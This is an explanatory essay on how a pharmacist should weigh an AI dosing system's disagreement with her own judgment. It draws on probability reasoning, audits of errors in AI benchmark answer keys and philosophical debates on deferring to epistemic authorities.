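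Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces white. The event is as rare as before, but the chance that the ball was white is less than 1%. Whenever he speaks falsely about a black ball, he has to call it white, so in 10,000 draws he would make, on average, 9 true reports of white and 999 false ones. The two cases differ in how probable this particular report would be if the witness were wrong.

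Price claimed that if a witness errs one time in ten, any event he reports is nine times as likely to have happened as not, even the drawing of the one black ball among 99 white ones. This is false if the witness misjudges the colour one time in ten whichever ball is drawn. In 1,000 draws, he would correctly report 9 of the 10 black balls but also mistake 99 white balls for black, so only about 8% of his reports of black would be right.

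Price is more convincing about the newspaper because its two in three is its record on unusual stories, so that figure already reflects how improbable such stories are. The pharmacist therefore needs to know which cases a track record covers. The 95% covers all plans, so she has to allow separately for how rarely patients need 20 mg. If the hospital had instead found that the system's unusually low doses are right 60% of the time, that figure would already account for their rarity, and she shouldn't lower it again.

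A motive or a habit can make one particular false report much more likely than others. Price imagined a group of people who bet that a particular lottery number would come up first. If someone who knew about the bet announced that this number had come up, they would hardly believe him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The same problem can arise in an AI system without any motive. The system might return 20 mg whenever the patient's weight is missing, or halve a daily dose because it has the wrong schedule.

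For example, suppose that 20 mg and 40 mg are equally common as right doses, and that the pharmacist's and the system's overall accuracies hold for both. Suppose also that when the right dose is 20 mg, a quarter of her mistakes are to write 40, and that when the right dose is 40 mg, a quarter of the system's mistakes are to return 20. The two quarters cancel, so the odds that the right dose is 20 mg rather than 40 mg are 4.75 to 1, the same as the 190 plans to 40 at the start. If a default setting makes the system return 20 mg every time it gets a 40 mg patient wrong, the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1. If it returns 20 mg in only one in a hundred of those mistakes, the odds rise to about 119 to 1.

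The pharmacist won't have such figures, but she can ask whether 20 mg is what the system would return if something had gone wrong. She should ask the same about her own answer, since 40 mg may be the usual adult dose, which she would write if she had forgotten about the patient's kidneys. An engineer who knows the system's common faults could help her judge the 20 mg answer better than she could from the system's overall accuracy.

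### Judging the system by its answer

An odd answer can also change what people think of its source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of fictional speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each speaker. One speaker, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, depending on the version, and recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised ratings by about 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1.

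The evidence that expected claims raise the ratings is stronger than the evidence that unexpected claims lower them. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the ratings, by about 0.5. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model a source as either reliable, so that it always reports the truth, or unreliable, so that it in effect tosses a coin. Collins and colleagues set out to test this model. Suppose that only 20 mg and 40 mg are possible, that the pharmacist is 80% sure of 40, and that the system has a 90% chance of being reliable. An unreliable system still picks the right dose half the time, so the system is right 95% of the time overall, as before.

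In 1,000 such cases, 20 mg is right in 200. The system is working and returns 20 mg in 180 of those, and it is broken and returns 20 mg in another 50 cases, 10 of them right by luck. So the pharmacist would see 20 mg in 230 cases, and the system would be working in 180 of them and right in 190. When she sees 20 mg, her estimate of the chance that the system is working should fall from 90% to 78%, and her estimate of the chance that 20 mg is right should rise from 20% to 83%. She can reasonably trust the system less because it disagreed with her and still think its answer is probably right.

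Her reasoning becomes circular if she uses her prior twice. After lowering the system's chance of working to 78% because it disagreed with her, she might use that figure to weigh the same 20 mg again. The chance that 20 mg is right would drop to 67%. Repeating the calculation would lower it to 49%, and she would go back to 40 mg without having learned anything new about the patient or the system. She can use the 78% for the next patient, if a fault would persist that long, but not to reassess this one, because it already takes this disagreement into account.

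People can mark a source down for disagreeing with them without noticing, because their poor opinion of it then feels like a separate reason to reject its answer. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with what they already believed. This was true of advanced graduate students in a laboratory experiment and of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when its result fits their beliefs, and to become suspicious when it doesn't.

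It may sometimes be reasonable for a scientist to mark a study down for its result, for the same reason that 4,000 mg makes a pharmacist suspect a fault. If the scientist's belief comes from twenty good experiments, a contrary result probably has something wrong with it. If the belief comes mainly from having dismissed earlier contrary results as badly done, it is no evidence against the next one. In either case, the scientist shouldn't then cite the low mark as an independent reason to doubt the result.

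In an alternative model by Olsson and Angere, a source can be less accurate than a coin toss, so its claims are a reason to believe the opposite. The people Collins and colleagues tested did seem to treat some sources this way. They believed a claim less after learning that an unreliable speaker had made it. A pharmacist who grew surer of 40 mg because the system had returned 20 would be reasoning the same way. With two possible doses, that makes sense only if the system is wrong more often than right on such plans. This is very unlikely for a system with a 95% record, unless it performs poorly on this group of patients.

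Merdes, Von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared these models in simulations and found surprising similarities and important differences. Both models work when the source's message arrives together with a sound prior. The danger grows over many cases in which nobody finds out who was right. If the pharmacist raises her opinion of the system each time it agrees with her and lowers it each time it doesn't, her opinion ends up measuring how closely its answers match hers. She would never lower her opinion of a system that copied all her answers, including the wrong 20%. She would lower her opinion of the system that is right 95% of the time on 240 of every 1,000 plans, including 190 where it had corrected her.

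Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated otherwise ideal reasoners who did not know how good their evidence was. Some judged a source by later outcomes and others by whether its reports matched their expectations. In some conditions the reasoners reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging their evidence, and in others no strategy helped.

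For doses, the hospital can avoid much of the problem by having the panel review a random sample of plans, including some on which the pharmacist and the system agreed, because a panel that reviewed only disagreements would never see the mistakes the two share. Where there is no outcome or panel verdict, as with many business strategies and essays, people have little besides their expectations to judge a system by, and they may have a low opinion of it only because it often disagrees with them.

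## How often does the mistake turn out to be in the human's answer?

Benchmarks, the sets of questions researchers use to test AI systems, produce many disagreements between people and machines. Experts write the questions and an answer key, and a system loses the point whenever its answer differs from the key. Scoring this way means assuming that the experts are right in every disagreement. In 2025 and 2026, several teams rechecked the keys for errors, usually with help from AI systems.

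### From 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, and expert reviewers checked each problem. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

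That estimate may have been generous even then. The secondary source systems-analysis.ru describes a sample of 35 problems in which reviewers found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. About 1 in 20 answers were wrong, but if the eight faults were in different problems, nearly 1 in 4 problems had a serious fault.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) gave the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%, counting hopelessly ambiguous questions as well as faulty answers. At the time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but used 10% to be cautious.

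In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

Epoch's announcements don't give how many flags the human reviewers upheld. A third of 350 is about 117, and Epoch ended up changing 147 problems, so either the AI review kept flagging problems after May or people found more errors themselves. The total suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the flags were correct.

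The earlier 2% covered only errors that someone had already noticed, and noticing one could take a mathematician days. Similarly, a pharmacist can remember only the mistakes she found out about.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes "small but critical errors". A missing assumption in a question can be critical even if the answer is the one its author intended, so the 42% is not the share of wrong answers in the key. Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed similar. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

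How often a system is right when it disagrees with the old key depends heavily on the unpublished split between wrong answers and faulty questions. Suppose a system is right on 87% of the corrected problems, and its mistakes are no more common on the faulty problems than on the others. If half of the 135 corrections changed the answer, the disagreement formula from the previous section implies that the system is right in 57% of its disagreements with the old key. The figure is 73% if all of them did and 21% if only a tenth did.

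### When both sides were wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, rechecked all of them. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged.

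When a question seemed faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, AI models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided, for instance because the experts disagreed or nobody available knew enough to decide.

Only 27% of the exam therefore passed outright, but the original experts' answers weren't wrong on all of the other 73%. That share includes the undecided questions, and some of the 1,143 had only their worked solution changed, which doesn't affect anyone's score. Comparing the models' gains on the changed questions with their gains on the whole test suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a new wording or a new answer.

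Those are the questions in the table, which gives the average over five attempts by each model.

| Model | Matched the original key | Matched the corrected key | Missed the corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 53% |
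| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 57% |

The faulty questions had clearly lowered the models' scores by many points. But even when experts had found the original question or answer faulty, the models missed the corrected answer about half the time. So if the pharmacist found out that her answer of 40 mg was wrong, she still wouldn't know that 20 mg was right.

In her example, both parties were wrong in only 4% of disagreements, but the share here is far larger. Of every 100 changed questions, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original key on about 86. By the corrected key, it was right on 38 to 52 of those 86, depending on how many questions it matched both keys on, so both sides were wrong in roughly 40% to 55% of the disagreements. This assumes it gave the same answers in both tests, although some questions were reworded between them. The high share is not surprising, because questions hard enough for an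 expert to get wrong are often too hard for the system as well.

Across the whole exam, most of the models' disagreements with the answer key still counted as mistakes after the revision. GPT-5.2 matched the original key on 33% of the text-only questions and the corrected key on 43%, so the revision removed a net 10 of its 67 disagreements per 100 questions, or 15%. For the other six models, it removed between 11% and 15%. These figures could rise if experts ever settle the undecided questions.

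The low shares fit the formula's prediction for weak systems. None of these models scored much above 40% on the original exam, so a model that disagreed with the answer key was usually wrong, even though the key contained many errors. The hypothetical system that gets 87% on FrontierMath would be right in a much larger share of its disagreements.

Some of the revisions are also poor examples of a machine correcting a person. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the main model then accepts or rejects. The task was to give the share of the draft that is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because a graphics chip runs drafting and checking with different routines that give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory requires.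 The original author may well have been right about real chips, in which case the two sides were answering different questions.

One chemistry question gave molecular masses that contradicted each other, so no answer could be correct until the auditors changed the numbers in the question. A model that gave a different answer from the original one had therefore not found a better answer.

Wrong answers were easier to establish in some fields than in others. Among the mathematics and biology questions that didn't pass at first, more than 92% were soundly worded, but 37% to 38% had a wrong answer in the key. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors left most answers as uncertain, partly because their rules limited repairs to subjects where they thought experts could reliably agree on the correct answer.

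A faulty answer key also distorts judgments of a system's calibration. On the questions the auditors corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points, so some of its apparent overconfidence came from right answers being marked wrong. The models were slightly less confident when a question was badly worded. Their average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the auditors fixed the wording, but a shift that small wouldn't tell the pharmacist much about a single case.

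### When the comparison is at fault

If the pharmacist wrote 20 mg and the system returned 0.02 g, a program that compared the two as text would report a disagreement. Many benchmarks contain errors of this sort. Stanford AI Lab describes a review of how one leaderboard graded the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. About 30 had some fault. Roughly 28 of those were grading faults, such as rejecting "$4.00" because the key had "4", and only about one was a wrong answer in the key. Such faults can affect a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second afterwards.

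For harder mathematics, researchers often use another AI system to judge whether an answer means the same as the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems and called the result Omni-MATH-2. They then had two judges grade the same answers: Omni-Judge, which came with the original test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

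The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements. Excluding cases where the test was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, the two answers were the same fraction, but only one was simplified. This figure of 96.4% comes from comparing two machines, so it is not a rate of human error. It does show that a strong system can appear to make a run of mistakes because the judge is weak.

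The test was at fault in the other 14 of the 100 disagreements. The key had wrong or incomplete answers to 11 questions, and 3 questions were badly posed. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 instead gave a general rule, all pairs for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1).

That rule also allows (9, 2), since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85, which is 5 × 17. So the key was incomplete. The weaker judge marked the answer right, but GPT-5 mini, the better judge, marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

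Programming tasks have no single right answer, so benchmarks grade a system's code by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

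That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model can therefore match the answer key from memory, which makes its agreement with the experts less informative.

### What happens to the AI's objections

An AI system can also be wrong when it flags an expert's answer as an error. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to about 42% in medicine and in tests of AI safety.

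People checked findings that the method produced with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, and confirmed many but not all of them. Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of tasks that AI agents do on a computer's command line, and its maintainers had already proposed fixes to some of the tasks. On seven other tasks, the researchers reviewed 11 of the auditor's findings by hand and confirmed 8 fully and a ninth in part.

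On two science benchmarks, only 50% and 41% of the auditor's findings fully matched faults that experts had already listed. Those lists may have been incomplete, in which case the auditor did better than these percentages indicate. Even so, the 25.7% is the rate of suspected major faults, and the true rate could be well below or above it.

AI models' error reports are more reliable on simpler material. Stanford AI Lab reports that when researchers had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

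The benchmark MedCalc-Bench comes closest to the pharmacist's work. A system has to read notes about a patient and compute a medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers to all 1,047 test cases without access to the original answers. A result counted as firm only if at least four of five separate runs agreed. In at least 286 cases (27%), the new answer fell outside the benchmark's margin for error or Gemini labeled the score impossible to compute from the notes.

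Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 cases in which the old and new answers were far apart. Their results matched the new answer in 37 cases and the old one in 10, so both were wrong in at least 3.

As percentages, these are 74%, 20% and 6%, which happen to be close to the 79%, 17% and 4% in the pharmacist's example. But the original answers were largely the work of AI. GPT-4 had picked the relevant facts out of the notes and a program had combined them into a score, so the result mostly shows a newer AI system correcting an older one.

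Mistakes in an answer key can also carry over into new systems, because developers train them on such answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced the original training answers with recomputed ones, a model's measured accuracy rose from 62.6% to 71.4%. A dosing system trained on a hospital's old prescriptions could learn the pharmacists' mistakes in the same way, and its agreement with the pharmacists would then be weaker evidence that a dose is right.

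### Experts who get a second look

In *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a team at Amazon measured human error more directly, by testing experts on claims whose correct verdicts it already knew. The team recruited specialists with doctorates to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields, and mixed in the known claims without saying which they were. Working without help, the specialists got 60.8% of the known claims right. The team attributes the low score to the difficulty of the task, not to a lack of expertise. Checking a single claim could mean reading long documents and combining evidence from several papers.

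The team then tried a procedure called audit-then-score in its DeepFact project. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with the current verdict on a claim, it must submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares these with the reasons for the existing verdict. If the challenge is stronger, the auditor changes the verdict before anyone scores the AI system. After four rounds, accuracy on the known claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%.

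The same experts did much better when they compared two concrete cases than when they started from scratch. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the AI's evidence, because Amazon's account includes no comparison with experts who simply looked at the claims four more times, and a second look often helps by itself. The account also comes from the team that built the procedure.

The pharmacist can't do quite the same with the system's 20 mg, because it came with no evidence. She could still write down her reasons for 40 mg, look in the chart for the best case for 20 mg, and compare the two, ideally with a colleague acting as the auditor.

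### From test questions to working decisions

None of these percentages applies directly to a hospital. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, and Ye's physicians examined cases where the two answers were far apart. Faulty answer keys are more common in cases chosen this way than in a benchmark overall. This selection is partly useful for the pharmacist, because she also faces a disagreement, though hers may be an ordinary one.

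Hard tests also tend to accumulate wrong answers in their keys. If the makers of a test discard questions that AI systems already get right, a question with a wrong answer in the key is likely to remain, because a system that solves it correctly is marked wrong. A pharmacist's mistakes at work are not selected in this way.

The auditors' use of AI could bias the results in the systems' favour. If the experts working on Humanity's Last Exam favoured the models' answers whenever they were unsure, the corrected key would contain some of the models' own mistakes, and the scores of around 50% would be too high. Alibaba also makes one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Its gain of 34 points on the changed questions was in the middle of the range for the seven models, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it in particular. That comparison would not reveal a bias towards answers that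 all the models share. The 37 out of 50 on MedCalc-Bench is less likely to be biased in this way because the physicians computed the scores themselves, although they also co-wrote the study.

People may make mistakes more or less often at work than when writing test answers. FrontierMath's problem writers had time to think and colleagues to review their work, which a pharmacist in the middle of a shift may not have, but most of her plans are far easier than a research problem in mathematics. A test question is also supposed to contain everything needed to answer it, whereas she may know something that the system was never given. The audits can't measure how often such information makes the human right. That requires field studies of people overruling systems at work.

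## Should you replace your own judgment or weigh it against the system's?

The pharmacist was fairly sure of 40 mg, but a system that is right more often than she is has returned 20 mg. She still has her reasons for 40 mg, such as the patient's symptoms and her experience with the drug, and she has to decide how much they should now count. Philosophers have long debated the same problem for human experts. Some hold the *preemption* view, that an authority's verdict replaces her own reasons on the question, so she should stop counting them. Others hold the *total-evidence* view, that the verdict is one more reason, usually a strong one, which she should weigh with the others.

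### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, devised the best-known argument for preemption, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. To apply it to the pharmacist, suppose that of 1,000 plans, the system gets 950 right and she gets 800 right, and they disagree on 240. If she always adopts the system's dose, she gets 950 right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she corrects 20 of the system's errors but replaces 95 of its right answers with wrong ones, so her total falls to 875. Keeping her own answer in any other randomly chosen share of the disagreements also leaves her below 950.

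But people who weigh their own reasons don't pick their exceptions at random. Jennifer Lackey, who defends the total-evidence view, suggests deferring except when you're certain the authority is wrong. Suppose the pharmacist is certain in 30 of the 240 disagreements because of something the patient told her. If she is right in 24 of those and the system in 4, overruling it in all 30 brings her total to 970, better than she or the system could do alone. If she is no more likely to be right when she is certain, she will be right in about 5 of the 30 and the system in about 24, and her total will drop to about 931.

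The track-record argument therefore holds when she can't pick out a group of cases in which she is right more often than the system. A defender of preemption can reply that if she can pick out such a group, the system was never an authority on those cases. This reply saves the argument but makes it less useful. The argument then shows only that she should defer wherever the system is more reliable, and she still has to work out where that is.

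The argument also assumes that she must give an answer. Arnon Keren, who defends a form of preemption, points out that a person can make fewer errors than the authority by suspending judgment in some cases where the two disagree. If the pharmacist wrote a dose only when she and the system agreed, she would make no mistakes in this example, compared with 50 if she always deferred. But she would also leave 240 patients without a prescription. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a wrong dose.

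### Counting the same evidence twice

A second argument for preemption concerns evidence that both parties have. The post *How to serve two epistemic masters* describes a contrasting case, in which two investigators have looked at different evidence about a crime and each think it 80% likely that Jones did it. Someone who hears both may reasonably be more than 80% sure. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start and the two bodies of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by four, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%.

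If both investigators looked at the same fingerprint, the second 80% would add little, because it would mostly count the fingerprint again. The pharmacist would likewise count the kidney result twice if the system had already used it and she then adjusted the system's answer for it.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues for preemption on the grounds that an expert has typically considered all the evidence a layperson has and is better at judging what it shows. A layperson who adds her own reasons to the expert's verdict therefore moves away from what she herself takes to be the best assessment of those reasons. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, describe the effect as *undercutting*, which means that new information removes the support a piece of evidence seemed to give. In Grundmann's example, Fred sees some widgets that look red, then learns that a red light is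 shining on them. They may still be red, but he can no longer rely on how they look.

Grundmann's three conditions are that the layperson has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. He thinks laypeople and experts usually meet these conditions. The pharmacist may well not meet them, because she is a professional who has spoken to the patient, while the system has only what somebody entered into the chart. She also can't see which parts of the chart it used.

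Grundmann rejects the objection that a user's disagreement can be a sign that the system has slipped, even if the system used everything she knows. He grants that experts make slips, but argues that a layperson can't use her own impression to detect them, just as Fred can't use the vividness of the red to show that his colleague was wrong about the light.

The red-light analogy doesn't fit the pharmacist, because her disagreement is evidence that the system has erred. Under a red light, white widgets look red too, so a widget's appearance carries no information about its color. The pharmacist disagrees with the system on 190 of the 950 plans it gets right, or 20%, and on all 50 of the plans it gets wrong. Her disagreement is five times as common when the system has erred, so the chance that the system is right falls from 95% to 79% when she disagrees.

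A user's own answer would carry no information if she disagreed with the system equally often whether it was right or wrong. This may be roughly true of a complete beginner, or of a question on which nearly everyone has the same mistaken intuition, but it probably isn't true of most trained professionals working in their own field.

At 79%, the pharmacist should still choose 20 mg if she has to choose now and the two possible errors are equally harmful. Preemption would lead her to the same dose, but she would be 95% sure of it when she should be only 79% sure, and that difference could determine whether she orders a blood test. She would also be 95% sure of the doses in the 760 plans where she and the system agree, although in this example all of those doses are right.

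### Lange's version for AI

Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have defended versions of the total-evidence view for human experts. They agree that your own reasons still count, but this doesn't settle how much weight each reason should get. The disagreement formula gives one answer for simple cases.

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI system. One is that even good authorities miss things. Users who know that a system performs very well may assume it has already accounted for their reasons, and its opacity makes this hard to check. Another is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. An AI system may worsen this by shaping what its users read, and it may give no sign of uncertainty that would alert them. A third is that a person who drops her own reasons may get none in return.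 A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning and adopts an unexplained diagnosis can't support it.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Lange doesn't measure how often it does. The third argument also assumes that understanding has value beyond getting the right answer. A patient with a clot may care only about the right answer, but a hospital that wants its doctors to notice the next mistake has reason to care about understanding too.

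Lange instead proposes deferring by default and withholding or reconsidering deference in any of four cases. By his definition, the system's output is a *contributory reason*, which the user integrates with her own reasons. The four cases might look like this in the pharmacist's work, each alongside its closest counterpart in Grundmann's version of preemption.

| Lange's reason to withhold deference | Example | Counterpart in Grundmann |
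|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The developer tested it only on adults, and the patient is a child | An expert has authority only within a domain |
| There are signs of bias or recurring error | It has halved several daily doses this month | Independent evidence against a source can cancel its authority |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A kidney specialist recommends 40 mg | The views of other experts still count |
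| The user has reasons the system probably did not consider | The patient has just said that she stopped taking another drug | An expert's verdict doesn't replace evidence the expert lacks |

The two views agree closely about when to stop deferring, although Lange presents his as an alternative to preemption. Under his rule, one also defers if none of the four cases applies. In that case, a pharmacist who followed it would write 20 mg, as a preemptionist would.

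The views still differ when she has several weak reasons for 40 mg, none strong enough to count as an exception. If Grundmann's conditions hold, she should give those reasons no weight. On a total-evidence view, they can add up, and even if they don't change the dose, they should lower her confidence in it. Lange's summary rule doesn't capture this difference because its only options are deferring and withholding, although his definition allows for it.

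The view a pharmacist holds may also affect how she works. Lange argues that people who have to look for exceptions will keep more of their skill than people who just pass on the system's answers. That is plausible, but a careful preemptionist would have to look for the same exceptions. The benefit probably depends more on whether the pharmacist works out a dose before she sees the system's than on which theory she holds.

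The fourth exception is the hardest to apply. When an opaque system returns an answer she dislikes, she can nearly always imagine a fact it lacked, so she would almost never have to defer. A fair reading would require a specific fact and some reason to think the system lacked it. A conversation from an hour ago that nobody has entered in the chart meets that standard, but a general feeling that the system is missing something about the patient does not. How well people use such facts in practice is an empirical question.

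Lange suggests that when she does have such a fact, she can either weigh it against the system's answer herself or give it to the system and ask for a new assessment. The second option is often better if the system is good at judging evidence and was only missing some.

He also thinks that few current AI systems meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. But a system that falls short can still provide evidence. If the pharmacist's system has a good record but no continuing checks, she should trust the record less as it ages, but she needn't treat it as worthless.

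### Does it matter whether the system is an authority?

Lange takes the term "artificial epistemic authority" from Rico Hauswald, who argues that some AI systems could qualify. Hauswald bases authority on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Other philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, which would exclude most or all present AI systems. But some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, and Lange takes this as a reason to reject the belief requirement.

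Several critics disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise and that high accuracy doesn't oblige people to rely on a system. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) argues that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* objects to revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI. Testimony normally requires an intention to communicate.

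This dispute matters little for the pharmacist's estimate. The track-record argument requires only a source that is right more often than she is. A thermometer can meet that requirement, and people can rely on it instead of a hand on the forehead without deciding whether it has beliefs.

Grundmann's argument assumes that the authority has considered the pharmacist's evidence and judged it well, which is a safer assumption about a trained physician than about a program that may have skipped a page of the chart. Accountability also matters. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, Ward (2016) argues that only a weaker form of deference than Zagzebski's suits the law, or any other setting where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. If a colleague asks the pharmacist why she gave 20 mg, "the system is an authority" is a poor answer unless she can also explain why she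 trusted it for this kind of patient.

That explanation has to come partly from her own judgment. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing something on its authority. Preemption still requires judgment at the first step, so even if the pharmacist stops recalculating the dose, she has to keep judging whether she should accept this system's doses.

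### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Philosophers who work with probabilities have a more exact way to describe deference. Adam Elga's example in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) is a local weather forecaster to whom he completely defers about the weather. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. In general, for a statement *p* and an expert:

P(p, given that the expert's probability for p is x) = x

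The rule describes how the person's probabilities should depend on the expert's before the person knows what the expert thinks. The expert doesn't always have to be right. If it rains on 60% of the days when the forecaster says 60%, and the person has no other evidence about the weather, it makes sense to adopt her figure.

If the person knows something the expert hasn't taken into account, the rule can fail even when the expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the pharmacist's system gave every dose a 95% probability of being right, and 95% of its doses were right. It would be perfectly calibrated on average, but she should be only 79% sure of the 20 mg, because she had arrived at a different dose herself. The rule would work again if the system had taken her answer into account.

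The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expertise, and they call for different responses. A *database expert* has more information, while an *analyst expert* is better at judging what one fact implies about another. The pharmacist's system may be either, both or neither.

Suppose the system's only advantage over a clinician is that it has Tuesday's kidney result and she doesn't. Once she reads the result, she can work out the dose as well as the system can. But if she had already read it and the system is better at predicting how a failing kidney clears the drug, rereading it won't make her predictions as good, and she may still have good reason to defer.

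She may also have more information while the system is the better analyst. Then she should try to adopt the answer the system would give if it also had her information, rather than its current answer or her own. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a *guru*. If the guru were a person she couldn't reach, she would have to guess at that answer, and she might guess badly, because a fact that seems to favour 40 mg might favour 20 mg once combined with the rest of the chart. With an AI system, she may be able to enter the fact and see whether the dose changes, if the system is designed to use that kind of fact.

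### Letting someone else decide

Elga's rule has a technical problem when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose the pharmacist defers to whichever of two specialists is better informed, without knowing which one that is. Dr Adams is better informed, but is only 70% sure of it. If the pharmacist supposes that Dr Adams is better informed, she must be certain of it under that supposition. But the rule also requires her to adopt all of Dr Adams's opinions, including being only 70% sure that Dr Adams is better informed, which contradicts that certainty.

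A popular revised rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt the opinion they would have after learning that they were the expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) agree that deference requires this, but show that it isn't enough. They imagine an adviser that always gives 80% to the false one of two possibilities, so someone split evenly between the two would do better to ignore it. The adviser still satisfies the revised rule, because the rule tests how good its opinions would be with information it doesn't have. If it learned which set of opinions was the expert's, it would also learn which possibility was true.

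"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to an expert when, for every decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney, and proves that it is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

They also prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates. Suppose the pharmacist learns only that the system's estimate of some quantity, such as the drug level in the patient's blood, is at least a certain number. If she defers to the system in their sense, her own estimate should be at least that number too. This is weaker than Elga's rule because it doesn't require her estimate to equal the system's.

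The condition has to cover every quantity that matters to a decision. Dorst and colleagues first considered a version that covered only the probability of statements. Under that version, for example, someone who learns that the expert is at least 70% sure of something should be at least 70% sure of it too. They found an example with three possibilities in which a person satisfies this version but would still lose, on average, by letting the expert choose whether to take a bet.

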